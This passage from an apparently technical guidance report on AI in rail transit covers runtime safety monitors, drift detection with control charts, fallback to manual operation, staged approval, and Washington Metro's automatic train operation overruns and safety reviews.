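2. Predict the state one step later if that command goes through.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there, allow the command.
4. Otherwise, use the backup controller's command now.

The third step matters most, because a system can be within its limits but already unable to avoid exceeding them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

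For a train, the backup command is to brake, and the state is recoverable if the distance ahead is at least the stopping distance, which is 107 metres for the earlier example of a train at 60 km/h. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and an AI driver commands the train to hold its speed 130 metres from an obstacle. A second later the train would be 113 metres away, which is more than the stopping distance, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, the predicted distance is 97 metres, which is too short, so the monitor applies the brakes immediately and the train stops about 6 metres before the obstacle.

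A half-second delay in the brakes would use up those 6 metres, so a real system needs a larger margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin, based on how fast the system can change and the time between checks. ATP makes a similar calculation, so an AI driver supervised by ATP would already operate in something close to a Simplex arrangement.

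*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit as separating capability from authority. The AI can be as complex as its developers like, but it controls equipment only while the safety conditions hold. Instead of handing over control completely, the monitor can also "shield" the equipment by rejecting or changing a single command, for example by reducing a requested 40% power cut to 20%.

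This separation also saves work, because engineers don't have to verify the limit again whenever the supplier retrains the AI model. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance doesn't replace confidence in the primary controller. Its guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the physical system, including how slippery the rails are.

The limit has to keep working when the AI fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a system safe only if the checker and the safety controller run in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the AI, one operating-system crash could disable all three. The checker and safety controller should therefore have their own computer, power supply and, where possible, sensors. They also need to detect missing or implausible readings, since a correctly programmed limit can still act on false data.

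Engineers have to decide in advance how a technical limit should respond when the data it relies on fails. Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system used on fighter jets, does not intervene, because a mistaken manoeuvre could fly the jet into the ground. Automatic train protection (ATP) normally brakes the train instead.

### Permitted commands that still do harm

A limit on individual commands may not prevent a harmful sequence of them. For example, a dispatch tool allowed to hold a train for up to 60 seconds could issue five 60-second holds in a row. Each hold is within the limit, but together they delay the train by five minutes and may leave other trains waiting in the tunnel behind it. The tool should therefore also have a limit on total hold time, perhaps two minutes per train per trip.

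It is harder to check whether a command suits the situation. During the 2015 smoke accident near Washington's L'Enfant Plaza station, the smoke came from ahead of the train. The control centre first switched on a ventilation fan behind the train, which pulled the smoke towards the passengers, according to Fox 5 DC's *NTSB*. Switching on a working fan is normally permitted, and a simple check of the fan's speed or electrical load would have allowed the command.

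Metro could not have applied a limit based on the smoke's position because it had no way to pinpoint smoke in its tunnels. Two of the four fans that could have drawn the smoke away had failed before the accident or stopped during it. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that a monitor can detect a violation only if it can observe the relevant conditions.

Hunter (2025) argues in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* that a railway's safe limits change as it moves between operating states. An agency could therefore set separate bounds for normal service, disruption and emergencies, with a conventional alarm or a controller selecting the set. The emergency set should probably give the AI no control over fans or traction power, because nobody can list every harmful combination in advance.

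### Limits for the traction-power scenario

In Echols's hypothetical case, the power-saving AI strands passengers because it treats some zones as "nonessential" during a disruption and restores their power too slowly. Echols blames unnoticed drift, but a model that had learned only from quiet periods could make the same mistake without any drift, and its accuracy might have looked normal until the disruption.

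Four limits in the conventional power controller would have prevented or contained the failure, whatever its cause. The settings are examples, and engineers would base the actual values on the trains' voltage requirements and measured demand.

| Limit | Example setting | Effect during the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on load shed | The AI may remove at most 20% of a section's power, and never take the voltage below the trains' minimum | Trains accelerate more slowly but keep moving |
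| Restore trigger independent of the AI | Full power returns if the voltage nears its minimum, a train stands between stations for two minutes, or more trains than scheduled enter the section | Power returns as trains start to queue |
| Time limit | Each reduction expires after 15 minutes; after four in a row, the AI must wait an hour | A frozen or mistaken AI can't keep the power low |
| Alarm | Sounds in the control centre if full power hasn't returned 30 seconds after the trigger | The power controller learns quickly that the restoration has failed |

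For example, suppose a section can supply 10 MW and each train draws up to 2.5 MW as it accelerates. On a quiet evening with two trains, an AI with no cap on reductions might cut the available power to 5 MW. If a signal fault then leaves four trains queuing, only two can start at full power. With the 20% cap, 8 MW remains available, so all four can start at slightly reduced acceleration before the trigger restores full power.

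The trigger needs its own voltage sensor and should get train positions from the signalling system, because the AI's forecast may be wrong. After the trigger acts, the AI should stay locked out until the power controller releases it. A false trigger wastes only some electricity, so engineers can make it sensitive. Auto GCAS could tolerate far fewer false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

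Automatic restoration must apply only to track that is already live. If the AI could switch a section off completely, automatic restoration might switch it back on while someone was working beside the rail. The software should therefore have no command for opening or closing the breakers that isolate a section.

### When stopping is not safe

Full power is a sensible safe state for live track in ordinary service. For many other hazards, engineers' first instinct is to stop the train, but stopping can make things worse.

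The right response to the smoke at L'Enfant Plaza changed within minutes. Metro's procedure was to stop all trains when someone reported smoke in a tunnel. Investigators said the train would have stayed out of the smoke if Metro had followed this procedure at the first report, according to ABC7 Chicago's *NTSB Reveals Probable Cause of Fatal Metro Accident*. Once the train was in the smoke, it needed to get out, but it couldn't back into the station, partly because another train was at the platform behind it, as New Jersey 101.5 reported. Dinh-Zarr (2015), of the NTSB, testified that firefighters evacuated the passengers about 45 minutes after the train stopped. One passenger died and 86 went to hospital.

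Aircraft engineers can't use stopping as a safe state either. Hobbs and colleagues note that the backup for a fixed-wing aircraft may be a circular path it can keep flying safely. For a train in a tunnel, the equivalent is usually the next clear platform. The train has to be able to reach that platform, so a conventional limit could stop the AI from sending a train into a tunnel until the platform beyond is free and reserved for it.

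Stopping trains can also be dangerous when a platform is crowded. If 60 people a minute keep entering the station, a ten-minute hold adds 600 people to the crowd. Staff should close the entrances and, as long as nobody is on the track, keep trains running to take people away.

| Hazard | Safe state | Danger in the obvious alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Person on the track | Approaching trains stopped | Continuing could kill the person |
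| Smoke in a tunnel, train still at a station | Train held with its doors open, if the station is clear of smoke | Departing takes passengers into the smoke |
| Smoke in a tunnel, train already inside | Train moved to a clear platform with the power on | Stopping or cutting the power traps passengers |
| Crowded platform | Entrances closed, trains still collecting passengers | Holding trains lets the crowd grow |
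| Crew working beside the live rail | Power off and trains kept away | Restoring the power could electrocute someone |
| AI bus dispatching fails | Drivers follow the last confirmed schedule | Sending every bus back to the depot strands passengers |

When choosing a safe state, an agency should first consider the hazard, where the train would stop, and how long people could safely remain there. It must then check that the train can get there if equipment has already failed. For example, if the plan needs four fans and two often break down, the agency needs a different plan or more reliable fans.

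Two hazards can also occur together. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft with separate systems for avoiding the ground and for staying out of forbidden airspace. Responding to the more urgent danger first may break the other limit. A transit agency needs to rank hazards in a similar way. For example, a train leaving a smoky tunnel should still brake for a person on the track, and the controller should get an immediate alarm because the passengers remain in danger.

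### Monitoring drift

Fixed limits block bad commands but don't reveal that a model is slowly getting worse. CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, which factories use to detect unusual changes in production, and thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. They don't provide a formula or any numbers.

One suitable method is the exponentially weighted moving average, which dates from 1959, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. It is a running average that gives recent readings more weight:

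> z(t) = λx(t) + (1 − λ)z(t − 1)

Here x(t) is the latest reading, z(t) is the updated average, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the latest reading. The average starts at μ, the mean reading from a period when the model worked well. The standard deviation σ measures how much single readings varied in that period. The monitor raises an alarm when the average leaves these limits:

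> μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ))

The square root accounts for the fact that an average varies less than single readings do. From newest to oldest, the readings have weights of λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on. If the readings are independent, the variance of the average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which approaches λ/(2 − λ). L is the number of standard deviations the average can move from μ before it reaches a limit. With λ = 0.2 and L = 3, the square root is one third, so the limits are μ ± σ.

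Suppose an agency records how far each day's electricity demand was above or below the AI's forecast. In normal service the mean error is zero and σ is 4%, so the limits are ±4%. A new timetable then pushes demand 6% above the forecast every day, a shift of 1.5σ.

| Day | Error | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.20% |
| 2 | 6% | 2.16% |
| 3 | 6% | 2.93% |
| 4 | 6% | 3.54% |
| 5 | 6% | 4.03% |

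The average crosses the limit on the fifth day. Real errors vary from day to day, so the crossing may come earlier or later. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* gives the average number of readings to expect with L = 3:

| λ | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a 1.5σ shift | Readings to detect a 0.5σ shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 842 | 6.6 | 37 |
| 0.25 | 503 | 5.5 | 48 |
| 1.00 (no averaging) | 370 | 15.0 | 155 |

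Results for λ = 0.2 should fall between the first two rows for both false alarms and the 1.5σ shift. That means a false alarm roughly every one and a half to two years with one reading a day, or one every five to nine days with a reading every 15 minutes. These figures assume independent readings, but a hot afternoon affects many 15-minute readings in a row, which could make false alarms more frequent. Daily averages reduce this problem but may not remove it.

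The agency should monitor the model's errors as well as its predictions. CISA and its partners give the example of checking a maintenance model's downtime predictions for outliers. Predicted downtime might rise because the model has drifted or because the equipment is wearing out. Comparing the predictions with inspection results can help distinguish the two causes, although the results may take months to arrive.

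This monitor can miss errors that cancel out, such as forecasts that are 10% too high in the morning and 10% too low in the evening, so a second monitor should track the size of errors regardless of direction. The agency should also keep μ and σ fixed until someone approves a new baseline. If software recalculated them every month, a failing model's errors could gradually become part of the baseline.

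The averaging also makes the monitor slow to react to a sudden failure. If the average starts at μ, a single reading must be more than 5σ from μ to cross the limits by itself. Echols's disruption could be over before a daily monitor raised an alarm, so the power controller still needs its restore trigger.

### Returning to non-AI control

When the average crosses a limit, the conventional controller should stop accepting the power-trimming AI's commands and return to its normal settings. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns railways, also calls for continuous monitoring that identifies, without human intervention, when to update a model or stop using it. Automation makes sense for withdrawing the AI's authority, but people should decide when to restore it.

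Where cameras have replaced platform staff, a drift alarm should slow approaching trains and send someone to the platform. The cameras should stay on until that person arrives instead of being taken out of service automatically.

The drift threshold also can't replace the hard limits. Zheng and colleagues stress that thresholds based on testing are evidence about how a system behaves and don't guarantee safety. The minimum voltage limit must apply even if the drift monitor shows nothing unusual.

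An agency can plan several degraded modes between full AI control and manual operation. For the power software, they might be:

1. Restricted: the AI may shed 5% instead of 20%.
2. Advice only: the AI recommends changes but can't send commands.
3. Conventional automation: the power controller runs on fixed settings without the AI.
4. Manual: staff operate the equipment, with fewer trains if necessary.

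A drift alarm should switch the system straight to the third mode, while a planned software check might need only the second. Sheh and Stanley say NIST's planned guidance may cover AI that degrades gracefully and alerts its supervisors. The control-centre display that shows whether the AI is on should also show the current mode.

The return to AI control needs its own rule. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that switches back once the system is safe and stable. This can work for a brief intervention, such as trimming one excessive command. But if the system is close to a limit, control may flip back and forth, which engineers call chatter. Requiring a wider margin to switch back than to switch away helps prevent this.

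After a drift alarm, the system should latch, meaning the AI stays off until someone deliberately restores it. The system should also latch after repeated small interventions. If the limit corrects the AI ten times in an hour, the AI is probably failing, even if the limit blocked every harmful command.

Handing control back to a human suddenly can be dangerous too. Suppose a dispatch AI is holding eight trains and preparing to turn two of them back when its server freezes. The dispatcher may not know why the AI stopped the trains or which holds are still active. Releasing all eight at once could crowd the next junction and cause a surge in power demand.

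When the AI fails, conventional automation should take over first to give the dispatcher time to catch up. A separate computer can keep a list of the AI's active commands and the reasons for them, while conventional timers release the trains one by one. If drills show that a dispatcher needs ten minutes to understand the situation, the fallback has to run safely for at least ten minutes without help. If AI obstacle detection fails on a train, the fallback should first slow the train to a speed at which the driver can stop within the visible distance, and then hand over the driving.

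### Drills without the AI

Agencies need regular drills to find out whether the fallback works. CISA and its partners recommend training and clear procedures, but they don't say how often staff should practise. A reasonable starting point is one drill per controller every three months, with extra drills after a major change to the AI or the timetable.

The first drills can take place at quiet times, with everyone knowing when the AI will be switched off. Later drills should include a sudden failure during a disruption, run on a simulator. Staff should also practise a partial failure in which the AI's screen freezes but its last commands remain active, since this may be more confusing than a complete shutdown.

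Each drill should measure how long staff take to notice the failure and stabilise the service, and how many trains an hour they can then manage by hand. If the line normally runs 20 trains an hour but controllers can manage only 14 by hand, the fallback timetable should have no more than 14. The agency should prepare that timetable in advance, along with passenger announcements and a plan for withdrawing the surplus trains.

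The fallback equipment also needs testing. Conventional software may still have last year's timetable, or a manual panel may have a broken switch that nobody has used since the AI was introduced. Occasionally running the service without the AI for a whole day would expose such faults and show how much the AI improves the service. If staff can't get through that day safely, the agency should reduce the AI's authority or add staff until they can.

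## Testing and staged approval

Before giving an AI system any authority, an agency needs evidence of how often it makes mistakes, even if technical limits contain them. CISA and its partners describe a basic order of testing. Operators first test the AI on dedicated test equipment, where crude models allow quick repeats. They then use more realistic systems with real hardware attached, and only afterwards test it in live service. The guidance gives no pass marks. An agency should set its own before each stage begins, because people easily find excuses for a disappointing result after seeing it.

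### Seven stages

In the earlier example, a dispatch tool can hold a train for up to 60 seconds before a conventional timer releases it. The tool could gain authority in seven stages. The pass marks are examples.

| Stage | What to measure | What lets the tool advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Forecasts of train arrivals on recorded days the model has never seen | Smaller errors than the existing software, on disrupted days too | Errors that grow sharply on disrupted days |
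| Simulation | Effect of each hold on passengers and following trains | Shorter waits, and no hold that leaves another train stuck in a smoky tunnel | A harmful hold in any foreseeable emergency |
| Hardware test bench | Response time; behaviour with lost messages or a frozen server | The timer releases the train in every test | One failed release |
| Shadow running | Proposals on live data that nobody acts on | 3,000 proposals without a harmful one, over a period with at least 20 disruptions | A harmful proposal, or results much worse than in simulation |
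| Advice only | Dispatchers' workload, and how they treat good and bad proposals | Staff reject most bad proposals without falling behind | Staff accept bad proposals as quickly as good ones |
| Approval required | Whether the commands sent match the commands staff approved | Three months with no unapproved command | One unapproved command |
| Limited action | Delays, and how often the limits correct the tool | The tool keeps its authority while results hold up | A drift alarm or repeated corrections |

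Offline replay feeds recorded data to the model and compares its forecasts with what happened. The test days must be separate from the training days. If engineers train the model on random minutes and test it on the minutes in between, the results will look too good, because the railway at 8:15 is much like the railway at 8:16. Replay can't show the effect of following the tool's advice, since the recorded trains moved according to a dispatcher's decisions.

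In a simulation, the trains respond to each hold, and engineers can add a fire or a power failure that the real line hasn't had for years. They should first check that the simulator can reproduce several real days, including a badly disrupted one.

A test bench connects real controllers and timers to simulated trains. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) recommends this kind of test to show that a model responds fast enough on the computer it will run on. CISA and its partners say that virtual controllers can speed up testing when engineers don't need to model physical effects.

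Shadow running exposes problems with live data, such as late or missing train positions. The rarer harmful proposals must be, the longer it has to last. If the tool makes n proposals and none is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is about 3/n when n is large. For 3,000 harmless proposals, the bound is about one in 1,000. At 200 proposals a day this takes 15 days, but 15 quiet days in May are poor evidence of how the tool would perform in a January snowstorm, so the pass mark also includes disruptions.

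Like replay, shadow running can't show what effect the tool's proposals would have had, because nobody follows them. An agency can partly make up for this by mixing the proposals with dispatchers' real decisions and asking an experienced dispatcher to judge them without knowing which are which.

The advice stage is the first real test of how staff use the tool. Many tools should stop there or at the approval stage, depending on the highest authority level the agency allows for their commands. A tool that fails should return to the stage where engineers can find the cause. For example, they go back to replay and simulation if the tool proposed a harmful hold, but if a dispatcher misread the screen, they can redesign the display and repeat the advice stage.

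### Washington Metro's return to automatic operation

Washington Metro's return to automatic train operation (ATO) is a well-documented example of staged approval under a regulator. ATO follows fixed rules and doesn't learn, so the case is evidence about staging but not about AI. Metro stopped using ATO after the 2009 Fort Totten collision. According to Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation on Red Line* (2024), separate safety-critical equipment regulates the restored ATO, and an operator always stays in the cab.

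On 9 December 2024, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), an independent regulator, approved automatic train operation (ATO) for the Red Line only. Passenger service under ATO began six days later. Trains soon started stopping beyond the marker for an eight-car train. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) reports 133 of these station overruns by late January, 119 of them in automatic mode. Some trains also stopped short or entered stations above the 42 mph limit. Metro identified operators' use of two buttons as a possible cause of the overruns and issued new instructions. In February, WMSC inspectors visited a training class unannounced and confirmed that instructors were teaching the new instructions.

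WMSC (2025) refused to let Metro extend automatic train operation (ATO) to any other line because Metro's safety certification had not adequately identified and reduced the hazard of overruns. By April, there had been 217 overruns in automatic mode and 21 in manual mode. About 38% of the overruns were by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. An overrunning train could hit track workers, and passengers might not be able to use every door in an emergency.

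WMATA, which runs Metro, had considered itself ready for automatic train operation. Its *Automatic Train Operations Update* says that staff had evaluated more than 1,300 station stops in tests and qualified 98% of the Green Line's operators. But 1,300 stops are too few to reveal a rare fault. WMATA's *ATO Riders Advisory Council update* (2025) reported that trains had stopped correctly in 99.98% of 1,158,288 automatic stops, or about two misses per 10,000. At that rate, 1,300 stops would have a 77% chance of including no misses. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate was below one in 10,000, WMATA would have needed about 30,000 stops without a miss.

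WMSC approved the Green and Yellow Lines on 20 May 2025, after Metro had demonstrated the safety measures needed for those lines, as WMSC (2025) records. Approval for the Blue, Orange and Silver Lines followed on 12 June, and ATO ran on the whole system from 15 June. The June approval had six conditions, which WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) lists. Metro had to:

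- finish adjusting the antennas on its 7000-series trains
- disable the button that cancels a station stop on those trains
- keep analysing overruns and documenting their causes
- check that staff were following the rules
- review operator training
- submit a technical analysis after at least 180 days of ATO on all lines.

None of the conditions set a maximum number of overruns, and overruns continued. WMSC (2026) reported an average of 216 overruns a month since June 2025, 199 of them in automatic mode and most involving 7000-series trains. WMSC had earlier counted only 538 from January to late October 2025, compared with 111 in the same period of 2024, when operators mostly drove by hand. The two 2025 figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but both suggest it was large.

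Metro then tried fixes at particular stations and on particular trains. At Arlington Cemetery, it lowered the maximum approach speed for one platform with a WMSC inspector present (WMSC, *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment*, 2025). In November, engineers installed revised software on two 7000-series trains and ran them overnight without passengers. An inspector on one train saw it stop with an error before entering McPherson Square station and, on the return trip, stop short of the marker there.

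In June 2026, WMSC (2026) noted that the new software was helping but did not appear to prevent every overrun. WMATA's *Safety and System Readiness Update* (2026) reported an average of 7.5 overruns a day. It also reported that the average trip was 1.5 minutes shorter and that no train in automatic mode had passed a red signal since the systemwide launch.

Starting with one line limited the consequences of the early problems, and the refusal in April gave Metro a strong reason to fix them. However, Metro extended ATO to the last three lines before solving the problem with the 7000-series trains. If Metro had set a maximum overrun rate in advance, it would have had to choose explicitly between fixing those trains first and accepting more overruns in return for faster journeys.

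### Why testing cannot clear a vital function

An overrun rate of two in 10,000 is easy to measure, but the failure rates railways require of vital functions are far too low to measure the same way. The top rail safety integrity level, SIL 4, requires a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or less than one failure in 100 million hours.

If dangerous failures happen at random with a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

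> P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound on the dangerous failure rate λ is the value at which e^(−λT), the probability of no dangerous failures in T hours, falls to 0.05. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, engineers therefore need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take about 60 years to accumulate those hours.

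| Required failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 22 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 60 years |

A single dangerous failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/T and extend the 60 years to 95. The calculation also assumes that the software and the railway stay the same throughout, but suppliers may retrain a model several times a year. Simulation can produce 300 million hours much faster, but it covers only the situations its designers thought to include.

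Conventional vital equipment couldn't pass such a test either. Engineers instead calculate its hardware failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. They control design errors by following strict programming rules and checking the written logic, but a learned model has no written logic to check. Zeller and Schnitzer describe AI as a new source of systematic failures, which result from design errors and recur whenever the same conditions return.

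### Other grounds for confidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it can combine test results with other evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which uses the broader term "assurance case", adds that the argument must be auditable. For a platform camera that can stop trains, the main claim might be that the camera makes passengers safer. Supporting claims could be that its requests reach the brakes within two seconds, that false alarms stay below a set rate, and that drivers still watch the track. The agency would support these claims with bench tests, shadow running and inspections, and an independent reviewer could challenge each claim.

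Writing a safety case doesn't make weak evidence stronger, and the finished case can be very hard to check. Zeller and Schnitzer cite one for a car's pedestrian-braking system. The safety case was huge even though the system had a very restricted use, and it was still unclear whether the argument was complete.

A separate conventional layer reduces how much the agency has to prove about the AI. Suppose an AI driver gives a dangerous command at most once in 1,000 hours, and automatic train protection (ATP) fails to block at most one such command in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, dangerous commands get through at a rate of at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing the AI's failure rate takes only 3,000 failure-free hours, and established railway engineering can support the ATP figure.

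The two layers must fail independently. If both used the same camera, and fog made both fail in one case out of 100, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher. ATP also can't detect obstacles on the track, so a driverless train needs another way to detect them. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight* (2023) proposes redundant detection channels that fail independently.

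*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train* (2024) tested an AI model that detected signals for simulated trains. With no extra checks, every run was safe, but only because the model kept detecting stop signals that weren't there and the trains made no progress. The researchers then added a shield that knew where the signals stood and stopped the train if the AI detected none at an expected position. With the shield, between 63% and 83% of runs were safe, depending on the settings, and missed detections still contributed to unsafe runs. The researchers also measured how far each train travelled, because a train that never moves is safe but provides no service. Transit agencies should also measure usefulness alongside safety.

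An agency can also limit a system to certain places and conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. Washington Metro doesn't use automatic train operation (ATO) in bad weather, when trains share a single track, or when workers are on the tracks, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain System Components* describes a German project to develop driverless trips to and from sidings, with no passengers and a top speed of 40 km/h. At a braking rate of 1.3 m/s², a train stops from that speed in about 47 metres, compared with 107 metres from 60 km/h. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports a successful demonstration on an open network. This is good evidence that the idea is feasible, but a demonstration runs for far too few hours to establish a failure rate.

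The human driver is another benchmark for obstacle detection. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, explain that an EU regulation allows a simpler safety approval if a computer vision system has functions and interfaces "similar" to those of the driver it replaces. Few measurements of drivers existed, so they published 711, covering reaction times and distances to obstacles of different sizes and contrasts at different speeds. Matching a driver is a more practical target than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. However, a model that matches drivers on average may fail in situations that a driver would find easy, so the comparison has to include unusual scenes as well as ordinary ones.

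### The safe.trAIn safety case

Germany's safe.trAIn project tried to build a safety case for AI that detects obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. It had 17 partners and a budget of about €23 million, and was planned to run from 2022 to 2024, according to RAILTARGET's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies for driverless*. The partners developed the train system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field, according to DIN's *safe.trAIn*, so the results don't come from passenger service.

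The project's method has four steps:

1. List the ways in which AI in particular could make the train unsafe, such as inaccurate labels in the training data.
2. Break each concern into goals for this train and its surroundings.
3. Turn the goals into requirements that someone can check, with a numerical threshold where possible.
4. Choose a test, measurement or review that shows whether the system meets each requirement.

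*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the method to one component, a model that marks which parts of a camera image are track. "Lack of robustness" is too vague to test, so a requirement could be that the model still finds the track when fog reduces the contrast by a stated amount. Setting that amount is difficult because engineers often can't tell how much a given weakness affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer recommend leaving this judgement to a team of railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists.

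The project's list contained 22 concerns. By Zeller and Schnitzer's account, suitable methods were available for 17 of them, including inaccurate labels, poor robustness and slow hardware. The project could not demonstrate a solution for four others:

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Proof that results from artificial images carry over to real ones |
| Corner cases | Reliable ways to find rare, difficult situations and to detect scenes unlike the training data |
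| Uncertainty | The project did not address it |
| Drift in the data | Methods existed, but the project had not applied them to this train |

The project judged the last concern, concept drift, irrelevant because obstacles would hardly change during the train's life. This is reasonable for the shape of the human body, but what people ride and carry does change, and an agency would have to monitor those changes as data drift.

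The share of concerns solved, 17 out of 22, doesn't measure how safe the system is, because the unsolved ones include rare situations, where a driverless train most needs to be reliable, and artificial images, which engineers depend on because they can't photograph enough real near-collisions. The two researchers work for Siemens, which led the project, so they had little reason to exaggerate its gaps. Fraunhofer's *safe.trAIn* adds that partners from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies prepared a conceptual assessment, which is a useful step but not an approval to carry passengers.

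### What the safety standards cover

One reason for projects like safe.trAIn is that the European rail safety standards contain very little about AI.

| Standard | Subject | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50126 | Managing safety and reliability over a railway system's life | Doesn't address learned models |
| EN 50129 | Safety cases for electronic signalling systems | Doesn't address learned models |
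| EN 50128 | Software for railway control and protection | Mentions AI as a way to correct faults and advises against it |
| EN 50716 (2023) | Railway software; the successor to EN 50128 | Describes the challenges in general terms in Annex C |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety in any industry | Classifies uses and technologies but sets no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | Follow-up to TR 5469 | Part 3, with worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026 |

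A supplier could truthfully say that it developed a product under EN 50716, even though the standard contains no method for verifying the product's learned model. The agency should therefore ask which parts of the product the certificate covers. CISA and its partners similarly warn that AI may not meet the rigorous safety standards of operational technology, and that international AI standards mostly suit IT.

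The car industry is somewhat further ahead. Its ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, describes how to develop a safety argument for AI, but Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it doesn't specify the safety requirements the AI must meet. In Germany, safe.trAIn led to work on two rail specifications, one for AI terms and one for operational design domains, according to VDE. Shared definitions will help suppliers and assessors, but they don't solve the verification problem. Until a standard solves it, an agency should keep learned models out of vital functions and rely on conventional equipment to keep trains apart.

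### Changes that restart approval

Approval covers one version of a system, used for a specific purpose in a specific place. Agencies in the United States already have a process called safety and security certification for new systems and changes to existing ones. APTA's *Cybersecurity Considerations for Systems Safety and Security Professionals* (2026) describes its main steps. Staff list the elements that need certification, set design criteria, run tests and resolve open items, then confirm that procedures, manuals and training are ready. WMSC (2026) warns that changes can create unintended risks across a system. It chooses projects for closer review based on their potential effect on safety as well as their size.

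A new display can make a rail yard more dangerous by removing a safeguard, even if the interlocking doesn't change. At Metro's Alexandria rail yard, operators of the old control board attached a physical clip where people were working, and had to remove it before they could move a switch or signal there. The new digital board had no equivalent and didn't show where workers were, so staff kept handwritten notes in a binder. Operators reported the problem in March 2021, but the fix made no progress until WMSC identified the problem that October.

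For an AI system, the stage to return to depends on what has changed:

| Change | Where to restart |
|---|---|
| Retraining the same model on newer data | Offline replay, then simulation and a short shadow run beside the old version |
| A new model from the supplier | Offline replay, then every later stage |
| A new line or type of train | Simulation, then shadow running there |
| A new command or a wider limit | A new hazard review, then every stage for that command |
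| New sensors or a major timetable change | Offline replay if suitable data exists, then shadow running |
| A security fix that leaves the model unchanged | Hardware test bench |
| Removal of another safeguard, such as platform staff | A new hazard review, before the removal |

While a new version goes through these stages, the approved version can keep working. If a security fix can't wait for testing, the tool should only give advice, or the conventional system should take over, until the tests are complete. The people who approved the original authority level then decide whether to restore it.

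Metro's experience supports restarting the process for each line, even if the software is identical. Overruns kept happening at Judiciary Square station, and Metro blamed electromagnetic interference there. The cause was still uncertain, so WMSC wanted a report from Metro and the equipment supplier. The trouble with the 7000-series trains likewise shows why a new type of train needs its own tests.

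A new use of existing equipment is easier to miss, because nobody has to install anything. Metro originally used an automated trackside inspection system to measure the distance between wheels. It now plans to use the system for wider monitoring, including alerts about worn wheels, failing bearings and abnormal heat. WMSC intends to examine how the system generates alerts and how quickly staff pass on the serious ones. If an agency later cut manual inspections because it had these alerts, the system would need another review.

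Retraining will probably be the most frequent change. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) proposes repeating the safety assessment in each development cycle. Software can produce much of the evidence automatically, which makes repeated approval practical, although Zeller and Schnitzer note that experts still have to judge some results. The agency should keep a fixed set of difficult cases, including every serious mistake the system has made, and reject any new version that fails one of them.

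Each new version needs to be compared with the version the agency originally approved as well as with the latest one. If the rules allow accuracy to drop by one percentage point with each retraining, a detector that initially caught 95% of people on the track could catch only 90% after five retrainings and still pass every review.

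## Network placement, access and logging

Tests of an AI system measure how the approved model behaves on genuine data. If an intruder takes over the model or falsifies its data, the test results no longer predict how the system will behave, and the possible harm depends on what the system can reach. The agency controls that reach by deciding where to place the AI on its network, which connections to allow and which accounts to give the software.

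### Zones and conduits

Railways use concepts from IEC 62443, an international series of security standards for industrial control systems, to divide their networks into zones linked by conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones, according to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies. For example, one zone might hold the traction-power controllers and another the timetable software. A firewall between them could let the timetable through and block everything else.

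Each zone gets a target security level. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility rail cyber-security certified* describes four levels, from protection against casual or accidental violations to resilience against nation-state attacks.

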